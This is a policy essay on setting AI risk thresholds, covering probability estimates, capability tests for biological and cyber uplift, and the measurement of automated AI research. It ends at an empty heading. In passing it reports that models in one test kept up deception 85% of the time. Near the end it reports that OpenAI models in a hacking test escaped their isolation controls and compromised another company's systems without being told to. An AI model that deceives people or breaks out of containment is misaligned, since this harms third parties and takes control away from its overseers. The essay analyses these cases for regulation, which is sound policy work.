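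Lohn gets a probability by dividing C by C + N, which assumes that what the expert doesn't know would split in the same proportion as what the expert does know. This assumption is fairly natural for a die with half its faces visible, but it is weak for an expert with 99.6% ignorance because it extrapolates from almost nothing. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] a probability of about 50%, not 25%. The general point still holds, because many different states of evidence can lie behind one probability, but there is no single correct way to convert a state of evidence into a probability.

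Regulators would usually hear from several experts, and the method of combining their views can greatly change the answer. Lohn takes two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined evidence fails to support catastrophe only when both experts are ignorant, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Combined Belief is therefore 0.32, higher than either expert's own, and Plausibility is 1 because neither has any evidence against catastrophe.

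Suppose instead that the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence that no catastrophe will happen. The experts then agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is the weight of their disagreement. Dempster's rule discards this 0.29 and scales up the rest to total 1, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule counts the 0.29 as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 but raises Plausibility to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

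| What the experts' remaining certainty means | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
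| Evidence against, from experts who are only 30% reliable and share their evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Dempster's and Yager's rules both assume that each expert brings independent evidence. When experts have read the same papers but interpret them differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average. The second case seems closer to AI, where most experts draw on the same small literature, so multiplying their views together would count the same evidence more than once.

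Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results. Belief and Plausibility also share probability's basic problem of attempting "to quantify the unknowable", and analysts have had less practice at estimating them. They would make awkward legal limits too, because while ignorance about AI remains high, a strict limit on Plausibility would stop almost every powerful model and a limit on Belief would stop hardly any. Lohn recommends only that officials keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

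### Deciding without a reliable number

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions are likely to increase existential risk. That belief compares two probabilities, though they have just argued that nobody can estimate either. They favour policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter wants policies that would also help if the risk is high.

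Narayanan and Kapoor's essay partly answers the question by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This argument is persuasive against a ban on AI development, but less so against audits or incident reports, which impose much less on developers. It also overlooks people who never agreed to bear the risk. They can reasonably reject a release based on a developer's hunch if developers can reasonably reject a ban based on a forecaster's.

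Another commenter argued that AI risk has no baseline, a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. One can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI companies make their models more controllable as a normal part of building a product that people will buy. A "probability of AI catastrophe" alone doesn't specify how much of this work is assumed. A regulator needs to know how the probability would differ if it approved or refused a release, and few of the published forecasts address that.

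Some forecasts about AI can be checked quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor encourage governments to use these. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts forecast the length of the longest software task that a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasts like this can help a regulator estimate how soon a capability threshold might matter, but not how likely a model above the threshold is to cause a catastrophe.

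A further reply is that regulators can't avoid judging the total risk, because approving a model, like setting a capability threshold, implies a tolerance for risk even if nobody states it. Suppose a regulator decides by expected deaths and expects a new model to save 1,000 lives through better medicine. If the feared catastrophe would kill 800 million people, approval makes sense only if the chance that this model causes it is below 1,000 in 800 million, or one in 800,000. The regulator should state this tolerance openly so that others can challenge it, but stating it doesn't help anyone find out whether the actual risk is below one in 800,000.

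### Calls for a stated probability

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a very powerful AI. They named it after Arthur Compton, a physicist who reportedly approved the first nuclear test only after calculations put the chance of destroying the planet below about three in a million. Tegmark's estimate for AI was above 90%. Compton's colleagues could use nuclear physics, while Tegmark's group relied on experiments in which weaker AI models tried to supervise stronger ones in games such as debates. Those experiments give real success rates, but applying them to the whole world requires many further assumptions.

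In 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked companies to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is no more than one in a hundred million, and compared this limit to the standards for nuclear reactors. The AI Futures Project's example of 1% per company per month, about 11% a year, is more than ten million times higher.

Because these limits are so far apart, a regulator might not need a precise estimate. The lowest median in the tournament was the superforecasters' one-in-a-million chance of extinction by 2030, or about 12 in a hundred million per year. If loss of control is at least as likely as extinction, even that forecast is about 12 times Russell's limit. At the other extreme, the AI experts' median of a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.04% a year, far below the AI Futures Project's cap. The disagreement between forecasters would matter most for a limit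 between these two. If the limit were 0.01% a year, for example, AI would exceed it on the experts' median for 2100 but not on the superforecasters', which is about 0.005% a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the median is still a guess because it only summarizes guesses, and some participants gave far lower figures. This objection is weaker against Russell's proposal, because developers would have to provide proof. A developer that can't support any estimate fails the test, however low the true risk may be. In practice, this would ban the most powerful systems until someone can show that they are safe. People who disagree with Russell mostly disagree about who should bear the burden of proof.

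Tegmark's constant and Russell's limit cover only loss of control. A developer could satisfy both and still sell a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen. The AI Futures Project's cap is broader but still leaves out smaller catastrophes.

### The same doubts within a single domain

Tegmark and Russell ask for the probability that AI systems will escape human control, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are strongest. Nobody has records of this happening on a large scale, or an accepted theory of how it would happen. Tests can measure how often models behave in certain ways, and Lohn mentions one study in which models kept up a deception 85% of the time. But experts still don't know when a model would begin to deceive people in ordinary use, or how society would respond.

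The risk of cyberattacks is easier to estimate. Lohn notes that they are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, and that analysts can break them down into steps. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel allow a rough comparison. The panel's median forecast of the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, about 1.5 times as much. Its forecast probability of a global AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. But the cybercrime figures cover losses from everyday crime. An attack that disabled a country's power grid would be far outside the range of that data, and extrapolating to it would raise the same difficulty as titotal's curve for terrorism.

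Asking about one domain at a time doesn't by itself make the numbers more reliable, because they are still expert judgements, like the estimates of total risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. In the full study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts put all 24 above 5% even assuming that developers and governments took practical precautions. The list includes environmental harm and inequality as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so "catastrophic" must mean something much milder here than the death of a tenth of humanity.

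A regulator who rejects a total risk number because nobody can estimate it can't consistently accept an estimate for loss of control that rests on the same kind of guesswork. Capability thresholds avoid only part of the problem, since whoever sets one still has to judge how much the capability adds to the danger, and for loss of control there is little evidence to base that judgement on. The difficulty of estimating probabilities supports separate thresholds only in domains where people know more, and so far that is much truer of cyberattack than of loss of control.

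## Are dangers easier to test one domain at a time?

The Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds by arguing that testers can already measure much of what a model can do, while estimating the risk from a general-purpose system is still "a complex and imprecise task". The same model may help both a vaccine researcher and a criminal, and the harm depends on how many people of each kind use it and what they do with its help. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds, and says risk thresholds could be a better basis for decisions once reliable estimates exist.

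The argument is mainly about the unit of measurement, but it also gives a reason to test domains separately. Nobody can run a test for catastrophe in general. Testing whether a model helps people grow a virus takes volunteers and a laboratory, while testing whether it can break into a network takes a network to attack.

### From a threat scenario to a trigger

Developers begin with threat modelling, a method they borrowed from cybersecurity. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how a model might contribute, or from a model's abilities and ask what harm they could lead to. In biology, the usual scenario involves a few people with little scientific training who want to make and release a pathogen.

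The analysts then ask what stops such people, and which of these obstacles a model could remove. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists five abilities: expert-level reasoning about biological threats, help with obtaining materials, help with design and troubleshooting, help with release, and carrying out biological research without supervision. Each needs its own kind of test. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, can show what a model knows. In red-teaming, biosecurity experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. Uplift studies compare what people achieve with and without the model.

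Testers also need a score that would indicate danger. For troubleshooting, one candidate is the score that a top team of virologists achieves on a test of laboratory problems. The last step is to define the threshold itself. By May 2025, six companies in the Forum had adopted versions of the same threshold, which a model crosses if it gives people with limited expertise significantly more help in obtaining, producing or deploying biological threats than other available resources would.

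The weakest step is deciding whether a test score crosses the threshold. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled which combination of test results is enough, or how much help is "significant". The companies also used different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever was public at the time of the test. Two companies could therefore run identical trials on equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions. A moving baseline lets small additions from many models build up, which the Forum calls "risk creep". A fixed baseline prevents this but can become outdated as threats change.

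When a model crosses the trigger, the developer then has to decide whether it is safe enough to release with added safeguards. According to the Forum, developers base this decision on the model's tested abilities, how well they expect the safeguards to work, and how resilient society is. These are most of the inputs to a risk estimate, so developers still have to judge the risk of dangerous models, even though a capability threshold saves them from estimating the risk of harmless ones.

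### Biology: trials and forecasts

Uplift trials come closer to measuring risk than other tests because they measure what people do with a model's help. In mid-2025 an organisation called Active Site ran a randomised controlled trial to find out how access to language models affects people's skills in a biology laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters had predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

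Their estimates also moved much closer together, which had not happened in the institute's earlier tournament despite months of discussion about human extinction. The participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, which may explain some of the convergence. Even so, this is good evidence for the Forum's position, because a test in one domain gave people who disagreed concrete results they could use to revise their estimates.

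The same forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found that AI increased success fivefold, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely. This makes sense if most of the risk comes from other sources, such as skilled people who don't need the help. For example, if a quarter of the risk came from people like those in the trial, a fivefold increase in that quarter would double the total (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2). The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but any estimate of risk based on the trial's results depends on facts about attackers that a laboratory trial can't provide.

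Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked for this conversion more directly in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% as a baseline and at 1.5% if language models had gained several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

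Testers can check whether a model matches the virologists, but the 1.5% is an expert judgement that nobody can check. The forecasts of total catastrophe are also expert judgements, though about a less familiar kind of event. If the 1.5% is right, the capabilities add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000).

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar probability using a simple model of attacks by lone individuals, based on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. If AI lets an extra ten in every hundred science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack, the model's yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That is ten times the minimum implied by the survey, although the rise in probability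 is smaller. The difference comes from the size of the epidemic, which a laboratory trial can't measure either. An extra 12,000 expected deaths from a rise of 0.85 percentage points implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

### Why a failed test doesn't prove safety

A model that passes a test of a dangerous ability has that ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but a model can fail for reasons other than lacking the ability.

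A test can also miss a danger by chance. If none of 100 participants completes a task with a model's help, the true success rate could still be 3%, because at that rate about one in twenty such trials would have no successes. A 3% success rate would matter a great deal if thousands of people tried.

Comparing two groups is even harder. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI, and AI raises this to 15%, the ten-point increase in the bioterrorism model. A trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If AI raised success only to 7%, the trial would need about 2,200 people in each group. Trials of that size are expensive, so a trial that finds "no significant difference" will often be too small to rule out an increase that a regulator would want to know about.

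Test conditions may also be easier or harder than real ones. An attacker may have more time or better tools than the participants, or a way of prompting the model that the testers never tried. Models also improve while researchers analyse the results, so a trial from mid-2025 provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

Test scores can overstate a danger as well as understate it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model that completes eight-hour test tasks can't necessarily do a professional's work for a day. The comparison is with someone new to the job, the tasks are better specified than most real work, and the results may not carry over from software to other domains.

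### Cyberattack: turning scores into losses

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object to relying on capability thresholds. They argue that without measuring the risk, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. The team, led by researchers at SaferAI, built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies attempts, chance of success and economic damage, as Anterola and colleagues do, but splits attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year.

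To estimate the chance of success, the team divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attacker has to complete every step, so the team multiplied the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. Testing a single step can therefore understate how much AI helps an attacker. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each step to 60%, the whole attack succeeds nearly 8% of the time, about two and a half times as often, but a test of one step would show an improvement of only a fifth.

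The baseline figures came from incident reports, case studies and industry data, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. One expert reviewed each baseline model. For the effect of AI, the team used the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Experts estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task from either benchmark.

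Human experts did this for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. A full set of estimates for this model was 50 figures per person, each with a range and a reason, and the experts revised theirs after a group discussion. Because this took so long, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight. The team had it answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

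The team also had the AI make estimates for the ransomware model, to compare with the human experts' estimates. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk calculated from the experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large. The eight models without human estimates may therefore understate the risk considerably. They may also overstate it, because the team assumed that attackers could get around every safeguard and that defenders wouldn't adapt.

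With the best AI of autumn 2025, estimated losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine models. They fell in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think the drop was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because the experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which lowered the average. The second cause is not evidence about real attackers. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

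Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase at that level of AI. Phishing depends on social engineering, the skill of manipulating people, but neither benchmark tests it. The simulated experts had to guess how well the model could manipulate people from its ability to solve hacking problems. A company that based its cyber threshold on these two benchmarks would be tracking skills that matter less for phishing.

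This evidence partly supports each side. As the Forum would have expected, the attempt to estimate losses from test scores didn't produce figures fit for a rule, even in a domain where incidents are common and experts can list the steps of an attack. But it did show where experts disagree, which a capability threshold hides. The nine experts' probability estimates were fairly close together, while their quantity estimates differed much more, and those differences grew as the benchmark tasks got harder.

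It also suggests that a whole domain is too broad to measure at once. Murray and colleagues kept narrowing their scenarios to make them accurate, and they say covering most cyber risk would take many more models. A single threshold for "cyberattack" therefore already combines many different dangers.

### Automated AI research: a precise threshold and a noisy measurement

Anthropic's safety policy has a numerical threshold for the automation of AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The number avoids words like "significant", but someone still has to measure the pace.

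In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from automated research. It relied on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small and asked coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

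In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it said the overall speed-up had plausibly passed a factor of two, and that METR calculated from the report's figures that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are consistent because the threshold is meant as an early warning, so a regulator would be wrong to treat crossing it as a measure of danger.

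METR wrote the review as part of a larger assessment. For that assessment, it spent eleven weeks between August and October examining the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the estimates as reported by Brinsa and in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

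| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| Benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

None of these can settle whether Anthropic was above or below two. It also depends on what counts towards the threshold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If only AI's contribution counted, a total of 1.9 would fall to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

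On 10 November Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in its technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

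So the decision rested on a forecast, which capability thresholds are supposed to make unnecessary. This forecast was much more modest than one of the probability of human extinction, since it concerned the company's own work in the near future and can be checked against later measurements. Acting on it was sensible, because a developer that waits for clear proof of a doubling will find out after the doubling has happened. But the trigger therefore depended on the company's judgement of its own prospects, which an outsider would have had trouble making. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors.

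Better tests may not arrive in time to help. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### A bias towards what testers can measure

When companies choose thresholds by what they can test, dangers without good tests tend to get weak thresholds or none. The Forum says that risks from autonomous behaviour, such as an AI system pursuing aims its developers never intended, are "entirely novel" and lack established assessment methods. Google DeepMind's exploratory thresholds for misalignment and Cohere's omissions fit this pattern. These choices are understandable, but knowing little about a danger is a poor reason to require less protection from it. The probability of losing control of AI is also among the hardest to estimate, so this danger is neglected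 whether regulators rely on tests or probabilities.

The quality of the tests doesn't fully determine how precise a threshold is. Biology has some of the best tests, including trials with people, but its shared threshold still depends on the word "significant". Automated research has much weaker measurements, but its threshold includes a number. The bias is clearer in which dangers companies include than in how they word the thresholds.

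Separate testing can also understate the risk when a model improves in general. A model that gets better at planning long tasks, finding its own mistakes and using software tools is likely to get better at hacking, AI research and planning laboratory work. The Forum advises developers to consider the five biological abilities together because they can reinforce one another. Companies rarely do the same across domains. A model just below the thresholds for biology, cyberattack and automated research therefore gets the same result as a model far below all three, even though its total risk is probably much higher.

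Testing each domain alone also wastes information. If a model does far better than expected on cyber tests, testers have a reason to doubt an earlier reassuring result in biology, especially if it came from a small trial or a weak attempt to bring out the model's abilities. Faster AI research also affects every other domain, because the next model arrives sooner and the old results stop applying. A company could respond to either by repeating all its tests, but a framework that treats each domain separately doesn't require it to.

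The index that METR used suggests a way to write a rule based on a single number. The index summarises a model's general ability, and developers can calculate it from benchmark results. A rule could require new tests in every domain whenever the index rises by a set amount. Developers could follow such a rule even though risk is hard to estimate, because the index measures capability and they wouldn't need to estimate the probability of any disaster.

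## Should experts in each domain set their own thresholds?

Someone has to decide which score is too high on any test a rule uses. A common answer is that virologists should decide for pathogens and security engineers for cyberattacks, working through the government departments that already handle those dangers.

One reason to let experts set the thresholds in their own domains is that the knowledge needed is so specialised. A model that can troubleshoot laboratory experiments adds much more risk if failed experiments are the main thing stopping amateurs from making a pathogen than if most amateurs give up earlier because they can't get the materials. A virologist may know which is true, but has no special insight into how long a city could cope without electricity.

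Some of the knowledge is also secret. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on society's weak points and on the number, abilities and motives of malicious actors. Such facts can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose a trial shows that a model raises amateurs' chance of making a pathogen from 5% to 15%. If ten groups try every year, the model adds an average of one success a year. If one group tries every ten years, it adds an average of one success a century. An intelligence agency may have some idea which rate of attempts is closer to the truth.

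In a footnote to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and co-authors say that separate risk thresholds for each domain can make estimation easier for regulators, because different departments may hold the information about different risks. This claim concerns who can estimate a risk, not who should decide how much of it to accept. In the main text, they also say that one advantage of risk thresholds is that a regulator can set them at the same level for cyber and biological dangers, which requires somebody to look across departments.

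Existing agencies also have legal powers and working relationships in their own fields. If a health agency learns that AI models have made one step of producing a pathogen easier, it could tighten the rules for laboratories, which might work better than any rule for AI companies. But agencies' powers seldom cover AI models. An inspector who may enter a laboratory has no automatic right to examine a model on a company's servers. These powers are therefore a good reason to involve the agencies, but a weaker reason to put them in charge.

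### Who knows what in late 2026

In the United States, the expertise is spread across many agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, is part of the Department of Commerce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, and a draft bill would give it a basis in law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Department of Energy runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and the laboratories that design the country's nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency has an AI Security Center, which would write a playbook on threats to advanced AI systems under a bill described by the Office of Sen. Young.

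Legislators have disagreed about which department should lead. A 2024 bill proposed a new office in the Commerce Department to guard against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, according to the Office of Sen. Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*. That list does not include loss of control. A 2025 bill would put the Department of Energy in charge. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes the department's experience in computing and national security research, but predicts that civil liberties groups and industry will question why an energy agency, rather than an independent commission, should approve AI models. The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department.

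Britain has gathered more of its expertise in one organisation, the AI Security Institute, which was founded in 2023 and works on biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises the institute's research in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. Because companies cooperate voluntarily, the institute has no guarantee that it will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's.

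The European Union has nearly the opposite problem. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, so it has legal powers that the British institute lacks. But member states remain responsible for national security and hold most of the intelligence about possible attackers. The office can hire virologists and security engineers, but it needs help from national governments to estimate the number of attackers.

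### A common hazard scale

One American proposal would keep experts in their existing agencies and have those agencies set thresholds together. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is a short, unsigned policy paper, so its political support is unclear. It calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies to agree on hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test these levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies, with full access to their models and facilities, to check that the safeguards matched the risk.

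The plan borrows from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels 1 to 4, which match kinds of laboratory work with precautions. Both scales have lasted, which is some evidence that specialists can turn their knowledge into rules that others can follow. But each scale covers a single kind of danger, so nobody had to compare a plutonium leak with an escaped virus.

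A scale for AI would have to cover several dangers. The agencies could place a cyber danger and a biological danger at level 3 because they expect similar harm from each, but they would then have to compare economic damage with deaths. Or each group of experts could number its own levels, so that level 3 would only mean the third step in that field. This would be much easier to agree on, but officials would have no reason to think that two models at level 3 in different fields were equally dangerous. The paper does not choose between these options. It also names no agency to settle disagreements and sets no limit on the risk that may remain once the safeguards are in place.

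### Expertise and authority

Estimating how much a model adds to a danger takes expertise. But setting a threshold also means deciding how much danger the public should bear. That is a political judgement, and a virologist has no more right to make it than anyone else.

Suppose two virologists agree that releasing a model would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which means 100 more expected deaths a year. One would release the model because it could speed up vaccine research, while the other would hold it back because the people who might die never agreed to the risk. Learning more about viruses would not settle their disagreement.

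*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler and co-authors, lists other judgements of this kind, such as how much weight to give the cost of safety measures and how cautious to be when estimates are uncertain. It mentions that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits on the risk to places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Engineers can calculate the risk to a school, but whether a school deserves more protection than an office is a question of fairness. The three authors consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds.

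Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with research institutions and universities as advisers. It lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, and the first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee's members come from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties, so the idea has support beyond the governing party, though the government is free to ignore the advice.

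American campaigners have focused on taking the decision away from companies. In a letter to the Senate in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for a law under which the government sets binding safety standards. Their request leaves open whether elected politicians or specialist agencies should set the acceptable level of risk. The work of setting a biological threshold could be divided as follows.

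| What the threshold depends on | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|
| How many groups are trying to make a pathogen | Intelligence agencies |
| How much a model improves their chances | Biologists and AI testers |
| How many people an attack would kill | Epidemiologists |
| How much added risk the public should bear | Elected politicians |
| How cautious to be when the other answers are uncertain | Elected politicians, though experts often decide by default |

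The two questions are hardest to separate in the last row. A biologist who reports the top of a range "to be safe" has made a choice about acceptable risk, and a minister who sees only that figure won't know it. Experts could avoid this by reporting a best estimate and a range, and leaving ministers to decide how much caution to add.

The FRONTIER Act divides the work differently. Congress would define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the Act itself, and each very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess whether its safeguards achieve them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the Under Secretary would license and oversee these organisations. Congress is the right body to decide how much risk is acceptable, but if its definition leaves much room for interpretation, private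 assessors paid by the developers will make part of that decision.

Secrecy makes it harder for the public to hold anyone to account. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Officials had, however, shared an outline with a handful of companies, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

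Governments have good reasons to keep intelligence about attackers secret, and even a capability threshold might reveal what officials fear most. A limit on risk reveals much less. A government could announce, for example, that no model may add more than ten expected deaths a year from biological attacks, but keep its estimation method secret. Outsiders could then debate whether ten is the right limit, even though they couldn't check the estimate.

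### Hidden differences in caution

When each group of experts decides separately how cautious to be, thresholds that look equally strict can permit very different risks. Suppose biologists and security engineers both use a limit of 1% a year, and both calculate risk by multiplying four quantities. The engineers use their best estimate of each quantity, while the biologists double each of theirs to be safe, which makes their calculated risk sixteen times their best estimate. The biologists' threshold therefore permits a best-estimate risk of only about 0.06%, compared with 1% for the engineers. Neither group has made a mistake, and neither would notice the difference unless they compared their calculations.

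Regulators in older industries have set very different limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey of several industries and countries in which the accepted yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treated one in a million as acceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treated one in a billion as unacceptable. Some of this variation may be deliberate, since some activities are more useful than others and some risks are cheaper to reduce. But it is hard to believe that anyone compared these limits and decided that they should differ by a factor of 100,000.

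### Dangers without an owner

Some disasters involve more than one domain. For example, a cyberattack could shut down hospitals during an epidemic. Security engineers might estimate the deaths from an outage in an ordinary week, while epidemiologists might estimate the deaths from an epidemic assuming that hospitals are open. Both estimates could be correct and still leave out the extra deaths caused by the two events happening together.

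Real incidents also cross domains. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal test of hacking ability in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. This was both a cyberattack and a loss of control. A team responsible only for cyberattacks might have concentrated on how well the models could hack, when it was more urgent to find out whether the test environment could contain them.

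Loss of control is the hardest danger to assign to experts, because no established profession covers it. Virologists, by contrast, share training, laboratory methods and a long record of real outbreaks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, says that loss of control does not yet have metrics or a system of certified assessors. Its reviewers expect building all of these methods and institutions to take several years, so the six months that the hazard-scale proposal allows look optimistic.

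If experts in each domain set their own thresholds, health agencies would be an obvious choice for pathogens and national laboratories for nuclear weapons. No agency is as obvious a choice for loss of control, though NIST, which houses CAISI, probably comes closest. Many of the people who know most about loss of control work for AI companies, so leaving that threshold to experts could give the decision back to the companies it is meant to restrain.

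### What a coordinating body could repair

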